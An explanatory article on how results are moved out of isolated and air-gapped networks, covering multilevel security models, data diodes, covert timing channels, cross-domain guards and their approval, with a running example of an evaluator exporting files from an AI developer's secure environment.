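# How results are moved out of isolated networks

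## Isolated networks and why results must leave them

An isolated environment is a network, or a room of computers, with no ordinary connection to outside networks. If it has no network connection at all, it is air-gapped. Armed forces and intelligence agencies keep classified files in such environments, and research institutions use them for personal records that scholars may study but not take away. Isolation makes theft harder, because an outsider has no network path to the files. It also means that people working inside have no ordinary way to send out their results.

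Most isolated networks do need to send something out. Ross Anderson's 2007 textbook chapter *Multilevel Security* describes intelligence analysts who read decrypted messages and agents' reports at Top Secret, then write Secret reports for political leaders and officers in the field. It also describes American plans for troop movements, which staff draw up at a high classification but must later send down as orders so that the units concerned can move.

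When data moves between two networks, the more protected one is the high side and the other is the low side. These terms are relative, so a Secret network is the high side when its users send a file to the internet and the low side when they receive one from a Top Secret network. An export is a transfer from the high side to the low side, and an import is the reverse. A spill happens when protected information reaches a system not cleared to hold it, usually by mistake. It counts as a spill even if nobody on the low side opens the file.

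### Why export is the harder direction

To move a file into or out of an isolated network by hand, someone copies it to a disc, walks to another machine and loads it. Exports differ mainly in that a designated security officer must first review the data, as Arnold (2016) explained to the US Army in *Strategies for Transporting Data Between Classified and Unclassified Networks*. The review makes exports even slower than imports, which are already slow. Arnold added, on anecdotal evidence, that officers who are unsure tend to refuse. Automatic exports face a similar obstacle. Radiant Mercury is a guard, a device that inspects each item and passes, alters or blocks it. It can handle traffic both ways, but as far as Arnold could tell, the Intelligence and Security Command had certified it only for imports. He expected certification for exports to be difficult, if it was possible at all.

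The theory behind this caution dates from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force worried about the security of mainframes that many people used at once. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, set out a general model of such a machine, which they extended in later reports. In the model every file has a security level, and so does every running program. Landwehr (1981), in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, gives the military version of a level, which has two parts: a sensitivity (unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret) and a set of compartments, which are subject areas such as NUCLEAR. One level is at least as high as another only if both parts agree:

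(a, c) ≥ (b, d) if and only if a ≥ b and c contains every compartment in d.

A Top Secret file with no compartment is therefore neither above nor below a Secret file in NUCLEAR, and the model allows no information to flow between them.

Under the "no read up" rule, a program at level P may read a file at level F only if P ≥ F. Under the "no write down" rule, it may write to a file at level G only if G ≥ P. A program that reads a file at level F and writes to one at level G must therefore satisfy G ≥ P ≥ F, so information from the first file can end up only at level F or higher. The same holds for a chain of programs, each reading what the last one wrote.

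The ban on writing information down to a lower level applies even to people who are cleared to read that information. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that ran in the Pentagon, shows why designers wanted this ban. According to Landwehr, the system stopped users from opening files above their clearance, but its rules still permitted some downward flows. A Trojan horse, a program that does something hidden besides its advertised job, could use those flows to copy classified information into an existing unclassified file without being noticed by the cleared user who ran it.

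The "no write down" rule considers only a file's labels, not its content. In the usual implementation, as Anderson describes it, a program gives every file it writes the labels of all the files it has already read. For example, a lunch menu typed after reading a Secret file is labelled Secret. Harmless material therefore piles up on the high side, and somebody has to release it. Landwehr argued that if staff routinely downgrade overclassified files, errors and deliberate violations become harder to spot among them.

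Every export is thus an exception to the rule, so it needs a trusted subject, the model's term for a person or program with permission to write data down to a lower level. Anderson's example is a word processor that helps an analyst scrub a Top Secret document until it can be released as Secret. A component is "trusted" if its failure could break the security policy, whether or not it deserves that trust.

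The model offers little guidance on how a trusted subject should behave. The computer scientist John McLean illustrated this with an invented machine, System Z, which obeys both rules but lets any user ask the administrator to declassify any file temporarily. Low users can then read everything without breaking either rule. Bell replied that changing labels was not a valid operation in the model, and McLean answered that nothing in the model ruled it out. McLean (1987) also pointed out that a rule in the model's own version for Multics, an operating system of the period, changes levels in this way, and that a model that never allowed such changes would be too restrictive to use. McLean seems to have the stronger argument, because a workable system has to let labels change and the two access rules provide no way to tell a good change from a bad one.

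The test has to come from a judgement about content, which can take several forms. Landwehr distinguishes sanitising a document, or removing its sensitive parts, from downgrading it, or lowering its label without changing the content because the original label was too high. He separates both from the aggregation problem, in which individually harmless items become secret when combined. His example is a picture of the Statue of Liberty and the caption "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon". Either could be unclassified alone, so a reviewer could defensibly pass the picture on Monday and the caption on Thursday, and the two releases together would reveal a secret.

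Imports are also dangerous, because a file from outside may corrupt what is inside. Ken Biba's 1975 model, which textbooks call Bell-LaPadula upside down, protects data by forbidding flows from low integrity to high integrity. A malicious program that arrives in an import may also tamper with a later export.

### Mistakes, insiders and compromised software

Anderson writes that designers of multilevel systems assumed that there would be malicious and buggy code, that most staff are careless, and that some are dishonest. Each of these problems can make an export go wrong, and a defence against one may not protect against the others.

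The most common worry is probably an honest mistake. Someone might attach the wrong file, forget that a spreadsheet has a hidden sheet, or misjudge what a paragraph reveals. Arnold describes manual transfer as prone to human error even for imports. Because the person wants the check to work, fairly simple measures can help, such as clear markings, a checklist, a quick look by a colleague, or software that searches for forbidden words.

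A dishonest insider wants the check to fail. They choose what to submit and when, and if they know what the reviewer looks for, they can split or disguise the material to get past it. A checklist that they fill in themselves gives no protection against them. Governments vet staff before granting a clearance, threaten legal penalties afterwards, and divide up the work. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Protecting Sensitive Compartmented Information Within Information Systems*, a manual for American intelligence systems, lists eight security roles and lets an organisation merge most of them, but it requires that different people implement and examine security at the operational level. This rule covers the running of computer systems in general, but the same reasoning applies to exports, where nobody should be the only reviewer of the material they take out.

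The third failure can occur even if everyone on the high side is honest, because compromised software can alter what they carry out. This hardly arises on paper since, as Landwehr observes, a pen cannot easily change or disclose a document without the cooperation of the person using it. A program can do both without its user's cooperation, and the user usually did not write it. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* describes the early form of the problem, in which ordinary operating systems could not prevent a user with a Secret clearance from using a Trojan horse to trick a Top Secret user into releasing Top Secret information. Landwehr mentions that a program could also hide information in its printed output by varying the spacing between lines.

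Vetting does not help here, because the person is honest. A second honest reader does not help much if both readers view the file through the same compromised program, because that program controls what they see. The check has to run on something the compromised software cannot reach, and it has to cover the stored file as well as the displayed page. An investigator who later finds a secret on an exported disc may not be able to tell from the disc alone which of the three failures caused the leak.

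### Four questions about any release

Computer science research on deliberate release is mostly about programs that handle secrets and must reveal part of them. For example, a program might publish the average salary from a confidential payroll. *Declassification* (Sabelfeld and Sands, 2009) sorts the many definitions of safe release in this research by what is released, who releases it, where in the system the release happens, and when.

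The "what" of a release can be defined exactly. Suppose that the secret is a whole number, and write s(m) for everything an outsider can observe when the secret is m. A policy that lets nothing out requires s(m) = s(n) for every pair of possible secrets m and n. This condition is called noninterference, and the salary program fails it, as does any program that releases anything. A weaker policy that reveals only whether the number is odd or even requires s(m) = s(n) only when m and n are both odd or both even. The outsider can then sort the possible secrets into two groups but cannot tell the members of a group apart. The number of groups gives a rough measure of how much information has escaped (two groups make one bit), so Sabelfeld and Sands treat "how much" as a part of "what".

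Limiting what information can be released is not enough if an attacker can choose which information comes out. Suppose a shop's records may reveal at most four digits of a card number for each purchase. An attacker who can choose the digits can learn all sixteen from four purchases, even though each release complies with the policy. The policy also needs to control who decides which digits are released. Robust declassification, one formal approach to this problem, requires that an attacker who can interfere with the system learn no more than one who only watches. For an export desk, the corresponding concern is that the person requesting a release might steer the decision about it.

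"Where" concerns the path information takes. The standard policy lets information flow from high to a declassifier and from the declassifier to low, but never directly from high to low, so all of it passes a point where someone can control it. A data diode, whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction, can enforce the path without restricting what travels along it.

"When" covers conditions and order. For example, a seller may release a software key only after the payment arrives. Sabelfeld and Sands also discuss a policy that allows either of two items to be released, but not both. They suggest it would matter if one item were an encrypted secret and the other were the one-time pad, the random key that decrypts it, because an outsider needs both to read the secret. Enforcing such a policy requires a record of earlier releases, which the reviewer of the statue and its caption lacked.

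They considered adding "how" and "why" but decided against both. They argue that "how" reduces to some mixture of what, where and when, and that "why" belongs to the design of a system, before anyone writes code. A human reviewer will often, and reasonably, want to know why a file should leave, but a good reason doesn't limit what else the file contains. The four questions come from work on programs, whose behaviour one can define exactly and sometimes prove things about. No one can prove such things about a person with a disc, but the questions are still useful for comparing export methods, since a method that answers one of them very well may not address the others.

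### The running example

An AI developer keeps an advanced model in an isolated environment, along with its weights, the numbers learned in training that are enough to run a copy of it. An outside evaluator, a person or organisation independent of the developer that tests a model's capabilities or safety, has spent a week working there. On Friday the evaluator wants to leave with six pages of notes, a 1,200-line test program, a table of scores and 3 GB of transcripts of the model's answers. All of it originated on the high side, so under Bell and LaPadula's rules all of it is high, even a page that records only the room temperature. The developer has to allow for the possibility that the evaluator copied down a trade secret, unknowingly or on purpose, or that software added something to the files unnoticed. A careful reader could check the notes in half an hour. The transcripts, if they are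 plain English text, contain roughly half a billion words, which would take one person about seventeen years to read full time.

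## One-way links and what they guarantee

Instead of carrying out a disc, the evaluator could send the files over a cable, provided that nobody outside could use the same cable to get in. A data diode makes this possible because its hardware lets data travel in only one direction.

An ordinary fibre-optic connection has a transmitter and a receiver at each end. A data diode keeps only the transmitter at the sending end and only the receiver at the other. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes one built for about $70, although commercial products can cost more than $100,000. It uses two media converters, which turn the electrical signals of a network cable into light, joined by a fibre splitter. One branch of the splitter runs to the receiving converter. The other loops back to the sending converter, which will not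 start unless it receives light. Electrical tape covers the receiving converter's transmit port.

A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but an intruder who takes it over can rewrite the software rules that do the blocking. An intruder who takes over the computers on both sides of a diode still cannot send data backwards over the link, because it has no light source pointing that way.

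### Sending files without replies

Most network software is designed to receive replies. Under TCP, the protocol behind most file transfers, two computers exchange greetings before any data is sent, and the receiver then acknowledges data as it arrives so that the sender can resend anything missing. These replies cannot cross a diode, so designers place a proxy, a program that stands in for the absent computer, at each end. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) describes this arrangement for industrial control networks. The proxy on the sending side completes the greeting and acknowledges the data in place of the destination, and passes the data to the one-way link. The data crosses under a simpler protocol that needs no replies, such as UDP, and a second proxy delivers it to the real destination.

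The acknowledgement the source receives therefore means only that the nearby proxy has the data. In *Covert Channel Elimination Protocols*, Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues describe the same weakness in a gateway they built to imitate both parties. It could acknowledge the sender's data before finding that the destination had refused the connection, and the data would never arrive. Arnold points out that with a diode the receiving machine also has to be running all the time, because anything sent while it is down is lost. Operators can send a file several times, or to several receivers, but this only makes failure less likely.

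Packets get lost even when both machines are working. Story and den Besten traced 99.99% of the losses in their Linux tests to a receiving program that read too slowly, which made its memory buffer overflow. Sending more slowly did not always help. When one thread of the program both read packets and wrote out the data, about 33% of transfers succeeded at 500 megabits per second, compared with 99.6% with no speed limit.

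Repetition is the simplest protection. Story and den Besten's program, pydiode, numbers its packets, groups them into chunks of 100 and sends each chunk twice. If a packet is lost the first time, the receiver uses the copy. Packets tend to be lost in runs (the longest that guided the design was 80 packets), so the copy has to be sent well after the original. If both are lost, the chunk stays incomplete. At the end, the program sends a SHA-256 digest, a short fingerprint computed from all the data, and the receiver compares it with a digest of what arrived. A mismatch shows the failure only at the receiving end, so somebody has to ask for the file again by another route.

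Error-correcting codes need less extra data. For example, if a sender transmits 5, 7 and their sum, 12, the receiver can work out any one missing number from the other two. Real codes do this with many packets at once, and they fail when a run of losses exceeds the number of spare packets. By default, the program lidi adds about ten repair packets (2%) to each block of about 500. Transfers that failed at that setting had lost a median of 57 packets.

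The table gives the results for one-gigabit transfers on Linux, with 10,000 trials of each setting.

| Program | Protection against loss | Success with little or no protection, no speed limit | Fastest setting with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | None | 93.89% | None found |
| UDPcast | Error-correcting code | 78.79% (code switched off) | 32 repair packets per 128, 3.98 seconds |
| lidi | Error-correcting code | 99.29% (2% repair data) | 50% repair data, 1.61 seconds |
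| pydiode | Repetition | 99.62% (sent once) | Sent twice, 2.35 seconds |

Ten thousand successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 in 10,000. Small failure rates also add up over many transfers. The evaluator's 3 GB of transcripts amount to 24 such transfers, and if failures are independent, netcat would deliver all 24 intact only about 22% of the time. According to Story and den Besten, commercial vendors do not publish reliability figures, so it is impossible to tell from public data whether the expensive products are more reliable.

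### Pointing inward and pointing outward

A diode that points inward carries data from the low side to the high side. It enforces Bell and LaPadula's ban on writing information down to a lower classification level, even if an attacker controls every computer on the high side. New Zealand's government security manual, published by the signals intelligence agency GCSB, describes this use of diodes to protect the more highly classified system. Arnold's example is a US Army cable called TACDIS, designed to carry unclassified position reports from soldiers' radios up to devices on a secret network. Such a link does not stop malicious data from entering the high side.

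If the diode points outward, the protection is reversed. Power stations and factories use this orientation to let office staff see readings from machinery without letting anyone on the office network control it. OT Security Notes' *Data Diodes* (2026) describes a pattern in which a server inside the plant records the readings, the diode carries them to a replica server outside, and office software queries the replica. Someone who breaks into the replica can falsify the copy but cannot send a command back through the diode, so the hardware enforces Biba's integrity rule.

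An inward diode prevents exfiltration, the theft of data by sending it out, through the link itself, but it may not prevent it through the rest of the network. To automate their experiments, Story and den Besten also joined the two computers on their test bench with an ordinary two-way cable and connected both to the campus network. This was reasonable for a test of packet loss, but on a real high side any such connection would have made the diode's guarantee worthless.

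The claim is false for an outward diode. The hardware will carry a stolen file as well as a temperature reading, and it doesn't limit how much data it carries in total. At pydiode's fastest reliable setting, the evaluator's transcripts would cross in just under a minute, and a terabyte of model weights (a round figure for illustration) would take a little over five hours.

An outward diode makes some thefts harder because an outsider cannot use it to log in, look around and request particular files. The thief needs an insider, or a malicious program that arrived some other way and can choose what to send without further instructions. But exports already faced both threats, and the diode lets either one send data out quickly unless something on the high side inspects each item first.

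Some sites need traffic both ways and install two diodes pointing in opposite directions. Arnold argues that separate entry and exit points let staff control each one tightly, though he concedes that a second diode may seem to defeat the purpose of the first. That control is an advantage over a two-way cable, but the two diodes still form a loop. An attacker might send instructions in through one and collect the answers through the other. The network as a whole therefore loses both the confidentiality and integrity guarantees, and its security depends on the checks at each point.

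### The Pump and the timing of replies

An inward diode protects secrets but makes delivery less reliable. Letting the high side acknowledge each message would help, but the timing of the acknowledgements can leak secrets even if their contents don't. A malicious program on the high side could reply at once to signal a 0 and wait half a second to signal a 1, while a partner on the low side measures the delays. This is a covert channel, a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it.

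Placing a gateway between the two sides helps only partly. The gateway stores each message in a buffer, acknowledges it, and passes it to the high side later. While the buffer has room, the high side does not affect the timing of acknowledgments. Once the buffer is full, the gateway can accept a new message only when the high side removes an old one. The malicious program therefore stops reading until the buffer fills, then removes messages when it chooses.

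Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, calculated how much this could leak. Suppose that a 0 takes time α and a 1 takes 2α. Every sequence of signals lasting time k ends in either a 0 or a 1, so the number of possible sequences is

N(k) = N(k − α) + N(k − 2α).

The number of sequences follows the Fibonacci rule, growing by a factor of (1 + √5)/2, about 1.618, in each interval α. The leak is the base-2 logarithm of that factor, about 0.69 bits per α. Using more than two delay lengths raises the leak towards one bit per α, so if the fastest possible acknowledgement takes a millisecond, the ceiling is 1,000 bits per second.

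Real channels are noisier. Ogurtsov and colleagues estimated a leak of about 33 bits per second through a gateway of this kind running on 66 MHz computers. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about eight seconds, while a terabyte of weights would take more than 7,000 years. The rate depends on how quickly acknowledgements arrive, so modern equipment could leak much faster.

Kang and Moskowitz worked at the US Naval Research Laboratory, and their answer was a gateway called the Pump. It keeps the buffer but changes the timing of the acknowledgements that go back to the low side. The Pump tracks the average time that the high side took to acknowledge its last m messages; call this average H. It then adds a random delay to each of its own acknowledgements, choosing the mean delay A so that the low side also waits H on average:

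A = H − O − ρs.

Here O is the fixed time that any acknowledgement takes, ρ is the fraction of time the buffer is full, and s is the average extra wait when it is full. If the low side waited less than H on average, it would send faster than the high side could read, and the buffer would fill and allow the leak. If it waited longer, the link would sit idle unnecessarily. Honest users lose almost nothing, because the low side could not have kept sending faster than the high side reads.

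Averaging weakens the signal because one slow reply from the high side shifts H by only about 1/m of the change in reply time. The random delay obscures what remains. Kang and Moskowitz drew it from an exponential distribution, in which longer delays are rarer but never impossible. A uniform distribution would have a maximum, and any delay beyond it would be an unmistakable signal.

They concluded that the leak falls from at most 1/O to at most 1/(nO), where n is the number of messages the buffer holds, provided that m is at least as large as n. A buffer with room for 100 messages would lower the ceiling from 1,000 bits per second to 10. They reached this bound by analysing three ways of exploiting the Pump. For the third, in which the attacker signals by shifting the average, they judged that the bound still held but did not prove it.

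Ogurtsov and colleagues objected that other strategies, or mixtures of these three, might leak more. They also noted that the average is a many-bit number that passes from the high half of the Pump to the low half with every packet. The objection seems right, though it shows a gap in the proof rather than a working attack. In their alternative, the Quantized Pump, the high half sends the low half exactly one bit every T seconds, to raise or lower the rate of acknowledgements by a fixed step. The leak cannot exceed 1/T bits per second whatever strategy the attacker uses, as long as the two halves do not also affect each other through a shared processor or other device. If T is ten seconds, leaking a 256-bit key at that maximum rate would take about 43 minutes. In their example, which allows traffic of up to 100 kilobytes per second, the buffer never needs more than 5.5 megabytes.

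The original idea became a device, and *The Pump*, by Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, traces more than ten years of its design and construction at the laboratory. But the device is for imports and could not carry the evaluator's notes out. On an outward link, acknowledgements would travel into the high side. They would not reveal its secrets, but they would give outsiders a path to the machines the diode was supposed to shield.

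### A diode or a hand-carried disc

Story and den Besten consider carrying USB drives across an air gap cumbersome and insecure, and they recommend diodes instead. Their case is strong for imports. A drive that brings in a software update may later go back out, and malicious software on the isolated network can write secrets onto it before it leaves. Data cannot leave through an inward diode. A site can get some of the same protection by using write-once discs and destroying them inside.

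The case is weaker for exports. Carrying a disc is slow, but the delay gives a reviewer time to inspect it, and the disc's capacity limits how much data one trip can remove. A terabyte would fill more than 200 ordinary DVDs, which somebody might notice, although it could also fit on a single USB drive. An outward diode runs continuously and has no equivalent limit unless its volume is capped separately. Breakdowns also disrupt disc transfers less, since a disc can be kept until the receiving machine is repaired.

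Sending the evaluator's files through an outward diode would spare the developer the risk of a used drive coming back into the building. The developer would still have to decide which files may reach the sending machine.

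## Cross-domain guards and their filters

Governments often use a cross-domain solution to decide which files may leave an isolated network. This is an approved system that controls access to, or transfer between, networks of different protection levels. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) compares it with an ordinary network gateway, which mostly controls connections, for example by allowing web traffic and refusing everything else. A cross-domain solution blocks all traffic by default and examines the content of each item before letting it through.

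### Access, transfer and multilevel systems

An access solution lets one person work on several networks from a single desk. The screen shows a window for each network, and only keystrokes and display images cross between them, so files stay where they are. The user needs clearance for the most sensitive network on the screen, and may still type a secret into the wrong window. In the "browse-down" version, a high-side computer displays the low side, and "browse-up" is the reverse. The Australian Cyber Security Centre rules out browse-up for classified information if the low-side computer is untrusted, because malicious software on it could capture the display or send commands to the high side.

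A transfer solution moves data from one network to another, in one direction or both. For two-way traffic, the Australian guidance calls for physically separate paths, commonly a pair of diodes with different filters for each direction.

A multilevel solution holds information of several security levels in one system. The US standards institute NIST's glossary entry *multi-level cross domain solution* says that it attaches trusted labels to objects and uses them to decide what each user may open. This avoids duplicate copies on separate networks, but every label has to stay correct for as long as the information exists. Australia had no authorised system of this kind when its guidance was last revised, in October 2021.

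Of the three, the evaluator needs a transfer solution, in which the guard inspects the files. According to Arnold, guards filter content more thoroughly than firewalls do, and must meet stricter assurance requirements and pass more extensive tests.

### One file through a guard

Suppose the evaluator pastes the table of scores into the six pages of notes and submits the result as a Word document. Products differ in the order and detail of their checks, but a typical guard would handle the document roughly as follows.

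The guard accepts the file over a connection that ends at the guard. It never forwards the original network traffic, so nothing hidden in the packet headers reaches the low side. It then checks who sent the file and whether that person may export to this destination.

If a release officer has approved the file, the guard also checks the officer's digital signature, a number computed from the file and a private key. Changing even one character after signing makes the signature invalid, so a compromised program cannot substitute another file. The signature does not protect against changes the program made before the officer signed.

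Next, the guard identifies the file's type. It cannot rely on the name, since anyone can rename a file. A modern Word document is a zip archive and begins with the same bytes as many other zip archives, so the guard has to open it to identify it. The document contains text, formatting instructions and the evaluator's table, which may be a complete spreadsheet and therefore a second archive within the first. The guard unpacks each layer and treats every part separately. If a part is encrypted, the guard has to decrypt or refuse it.

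The guard then compares each part with a schema, a formal description of its allowed structure and values. The schema for the table might require every row to contain a test name from a fixed list and a score between 0 and 100. A row with an extra column or a score of 250 would fail. Tenable's *Security Policy Filters*, which reproduces older NIST guidance, also mentions limits on file length and field size.

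The guard checks words and labels after unpacking, because text inside a zip archive is usually compressed and a search of the raw file would miss it. It checks that the destination may receive material with the document's classification label. It also searches for forbidden words, such as project code names.

A Word document may contain material that would not appear on the printed page, including comments, deleted text kept as tracked changes, and macros (small programs stored in the file). One way to remove it is content disarm and reconstruction, in which the guard takes the file apart, drops every element that does not conform to the specification for that file type, and builds a clean copy. Tracked changes do conform to the Word specification, so a filter that removes only irregular elements would keep them. The site has to forbid them explicitly or convert the document to a simpler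 format, such as plain text, which has no separate place to store them. Conversion loses the layout, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre advises telling users when a guard will alter their data. The guard can then check the new file against a schema again.

Cleaning a file and sending it on works better for imports than for exports. Federal News Network's *Defense, intel agencies look to “raise the bar” on cybersecurity* quotes John Meyer, an executive at the contractor Arcfield, who favours removing malware from a document so that it can be delivered instead of quarantined. This makes sense when the malware is unrelated to the text. But a forbidden code name in an export suggests that the author misjudged the whole document, and deleting the name could leave the secret in the next sentence, so stopping the file seems safer.

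Some files also go to a human reviewer. The Australian guidance warns that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and that they get worse as items become longer or more frequent. The guard should therefore reveal hidden content to the reviewer. It should also show the rebuilt file that will leave the network, because a review of the original could miss errors introduced during rebuilding.

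NIST calls for a release process that does not filter content. This process checks the filters' records to confirm that the content passed, then moves the file on. The guard logs every filtering action and its result. If the log contains the forbidden words that the guard found, it is also sensitive and belongs on the high side.

Many of these steps correspond to entries in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of safeguards. Its control AC-4 requires a system to enforce approved rules about where information may flow, and numbered enhancements add more specific requirements. Open Security Architecture's *AC-04 Information Flow Enforcement* reproduces the wording, which leaves many blanks for each organisation to fill in.

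| Step | AC-4 enhancements | What the organisation has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Check the sender | 17 | Whether to identify organisations, systems, applications, services or individuals |
| Identify the format | 12 | Which data type identifiers to validate |
| Unpack the file | 5, 13 | Which parts to check separately, and what one file may embed in another |
| Compare with a schema | 14 | Which filters to use to restrict structure and content |
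| Check labels and words | 1, 15 | Which labels count, and what information may not leave |
| Remove or rebuild content | 24, 25 | Whether to target malicious code, hidden data, spills or a combination |
| Ask a person | 9 | Which flows need review, and under what conditions |
| Handle a filter failure | 8, 31 | Whether to block, strip, modify or quarantine the data (failed content may not reach the low side) |
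| Keep a record | 26 | Nothing: the guard records all filtering actions and results |

Two guards could therefore both satisfy enhancement 15 even if one searches for five forbidden words and the other for five thousand. Compliance shows that a check exists, but someone has to examine its settings to learn what it would catch.

SC-46, a separate control, requires a mechanism that enforces policy between the interfaces of the connected networks. Open Security Architecture's *SC-46 Cross Domain Policy Enforcement* includes NIST's advice not to create a logical path between those interfaces, since data could then bypass the mechanism. For example, a maintenance connection that joined both sides would let data bypass even excellent filters. NIST also notes that a site may need strong physical isolation to rule out covert channels.

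### Position reports and paragraphs

Guards work best on messages with a fixed format. Suppose a vehicle's position report has four fields: a unit number from 1 to 500, the time of day to the nearest second, and a latitude and longitude to four decimal places of a degree. The guard can reject any message with a missing field, an extra field or a value out of range. The number of different messages that could still pass is

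500 × 86,400 × 1,800,001 × 3,600,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁰.

That is about 68 bits, so the contents of one report cannot carry even nine bytes, whatever the sender intends.

The guard can narrow this further by taking the unit number from the sender's login and the time from its own clock. If the vehicle reports once a minute and cannot travel more than two kilometres in that time, about 100,000 positions near the equator remain plausible, so each report can carry roughly 17 bits. A compromised program could use those bits to leak data, but slowly.

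Schema checks on fixed-format messages are nearly complete because the person who wrote the schema could decide in advance whether every message of that form was fit to leave. They do not establish, for example, that a vehicle's reported position is true, or that its presence there is harmless today. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wants each fixed-format message to include a classification field, which the guard compares with the destination. This comparison is reliable only if the person or program that filled in the field did so correctly.

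The schema offers much less protection when the result is prose. Even if it limited a paragraph to exactly 500 characters, all of them letters or spaces, it would still allow 27⁵⁰⁰ different paragraphs, or about 2,377 bits, and the form of a paragraph gives almost no indication of whether it is secret. For example, the evaluator might write, "The team halved the number of layers and trained for twice as long." Recognising this as a trade secret would require understanding the sentence and knowing what the developer has already published. A word filter would probably pass it because it contains no code name, but might block the harmless sentence "Nothing on this page is secret" because it contains the word "secret".

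A longer word list catches more mistakes but also stops more harmless text, and a dishonest insider can choose other words. According to the Australian guidance, word filtering alone will not stop deliberate theft, and a solution that handles complex data is unlikely to eliminate theft entirely because there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data in a valid file.

The evaluator's files range between these extremes. The table of scores resembles a position report. If the test names are fixed and each score runs from 0.0 to 100.0, a score carries about 10 bits, so a thousand scores carry about 1.2 kilobytes. The test program looks structured because software can confirm that it is valid code, but its comments and variable names are free text. The transcripts are prose. A guard could therefore release the table almost automatically, but the transcripts would need some other safeguard.

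The Air Force Research Laboratory's *X-ARBITOR* describes an American guard that can add a filter for a new fixed format once someone supplies a description of the format, without any change to the program's code. The guard also accepts Word and PDF files, which it takes apart recursively.

### The American approval system

In the United States, an office within the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence agency, sets the security requirements for the government's cross-domain solutions. Its other duties include overseeing tests, advising agencies and researching threats to these systems, according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. The White House gave the office national authority over cross-domain solutions in National Security Memorandum 8 of 19 January 2022, as Boyd explains in conference slides. Federal News Network reports that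 the memorandum also required defence and intelligence agencies to inventory their cross-domain solutions.

Raise the Bar is the office's strategy for improving these products. It covers all cross-domain solutions that protect US classified information, as well as those for sale abroad. According to Green Hills Software, a supplier of operating systems, the strategy was first published in 2018, and agencies must report their progress towards meeting it and any lack of funding that prevents them from doing so.

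The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) sets out how approval works within the armed forces. A unit that needs to connect two networks should first look for a shared service that an approved provider already runs. If none is suitable, it can consider another solution already in operation, a separate product from an approved "baseline list", or new technology. Operating anything not on the baseline list requires a letter of exception, and a second list names older products that units have to replace. One official authorises the system to operate, and a departmental risk committee decides whether the connection is acceptable. The office that managed both lists preceded the NSA's present office, which keeps a list of products that comply with Raise the Bar, according to Bachicha's *Birds of a Feather* (2022).

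Shared cross-domain services expanded in 2025. In January, the U.S. Army's *Army Cross Domain Solution as a Service Policy* (2025) set rules for using them across the Army. In June, Mohseni reported in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (2025) that the Defense Information Systems Agency had gained approval to use an Amazon cloud product between its unclassified and classified software development environments. Before that, staff often moved files by burning them onto CDs.

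When networks share a guard, fewer devices need expert staff and inspection, but one flaw can expose many networks. The guard that X-ARBITOR replaces could connect one high-side network to up to eight low-side destinations, according to Arnold, and X-ARBITOR can control flows among up to 22 networks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that more connections give attackers more targets and make it harder to keep flows apart. It also warns that accepting a guard's risk for one use does not make that risk acceptable for another. An AI developer that borrowed a guard approved for position reports would have to assess it again for transcripts.

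The best-known design rule in Raise the Bar, RAIN, is that filters should be redundant, always invoked, independently implemented and non-bypassable. Forcepoint's *Does Your Transfer Guard Raise The Bar?*, a sales document, interprets this as two independent filters for each type of data. NIST's enhancement 27 is much the same, and its explanation sets a strict test of independence: the filters should use different code and supporting libraries. Two image filters from different companies would fail that test if both used the same library to read JPEG files.

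"Always invoked" and "non-bypassable" concern the route a file takes. Enhancement 28 requires a linear pipeline, in which the output of one filter is the only input to the next. If the guard instead chose among parallel branches, an attacker might disguise a document as an image so that the guard sends it down a branch with no word filter.

### When the guard is the target

A guard connects to both networks and has to read files that an attacker may have written. Software that reads complicated formats often contains bugs, so a malicious program on the high side could create a document that takes control of the filter inspecting it. The attacker would then control a machine that is allowed to send data out. Adding a guard can therefore make an isolated network less secure. Franco, a computer scientist at the University of Cincinnati, argues that current cross-domain solutions use "sub-optimal"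 trusted computing bases, meaning the hardware and software that have to work correctly for the security policy to hold.

The main defence against faulty filter code is to pass each file through independent filters in sequence. An attacker who takes over one filter can pass a bad file to the next, but needs a different bug to defeat it. If each filter misses one malicious file in 100 and their failures are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. The improvement is smaller if both suppliers misread the same ambiguous line in a file format's specification. Redundancy also does little to correct a faulty policy. If the site gives both filters the same incomplete word list, the second filter adds no protection for a secret that contains none of those words.

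Another reply is to make the last check so simple that it has few bugs to exploit. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) describes software that converts a complex document into a simple format and a hardware engine that then verifies the structure of the result. Even an attacker who controls the conversion software can send only well-formed data in the simple format, though that data could still contain a secret. Everfox sells such equipment, but the reasoning does not depend on its product.

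The guard also needs protection from tampering. Mercury Systems' *Protect the gatekeeper* argues for tamper-resistant equipment, which the company has an interest in selling. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends hardware that detects physical interference, a startup process that runs only trusted software, and filters that reset between sessions so that an intruder cannot remain in them. Administrators should manage the guard from the high side or over a separate connection, and no single person should be able to change the whole path. The last rule matters because NIST's enhancement 10 allows privileged administrators to switch filters off under conditions that the organisation sets, so a dishonest administrator might not need to find a bug to get past them.

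Attackers can also interfere with the systems a guard depends on, such as its clock, its audit records or the service that confirms users' identities. The guard should normally block everything if a component fails. It should also not give detailed reasons for blocking a file, because an attacker could resubmit the file repeatedly and learn which words trigger the filter. Withholding the reasons frustrates honest users, who need to know what to correct, so a sensible compromise would be to give them to a release officer.

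### Britain's new approach

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) changed its advice on cross-domain security in May 2026. According to UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security*, the earlier guidance had 13 principles, each describing how a solution should protect against one type of attack. The law firm Osborne Clarke's bulletin *Cyber security* (2026) reports that six design principles have replaced them for new systems.

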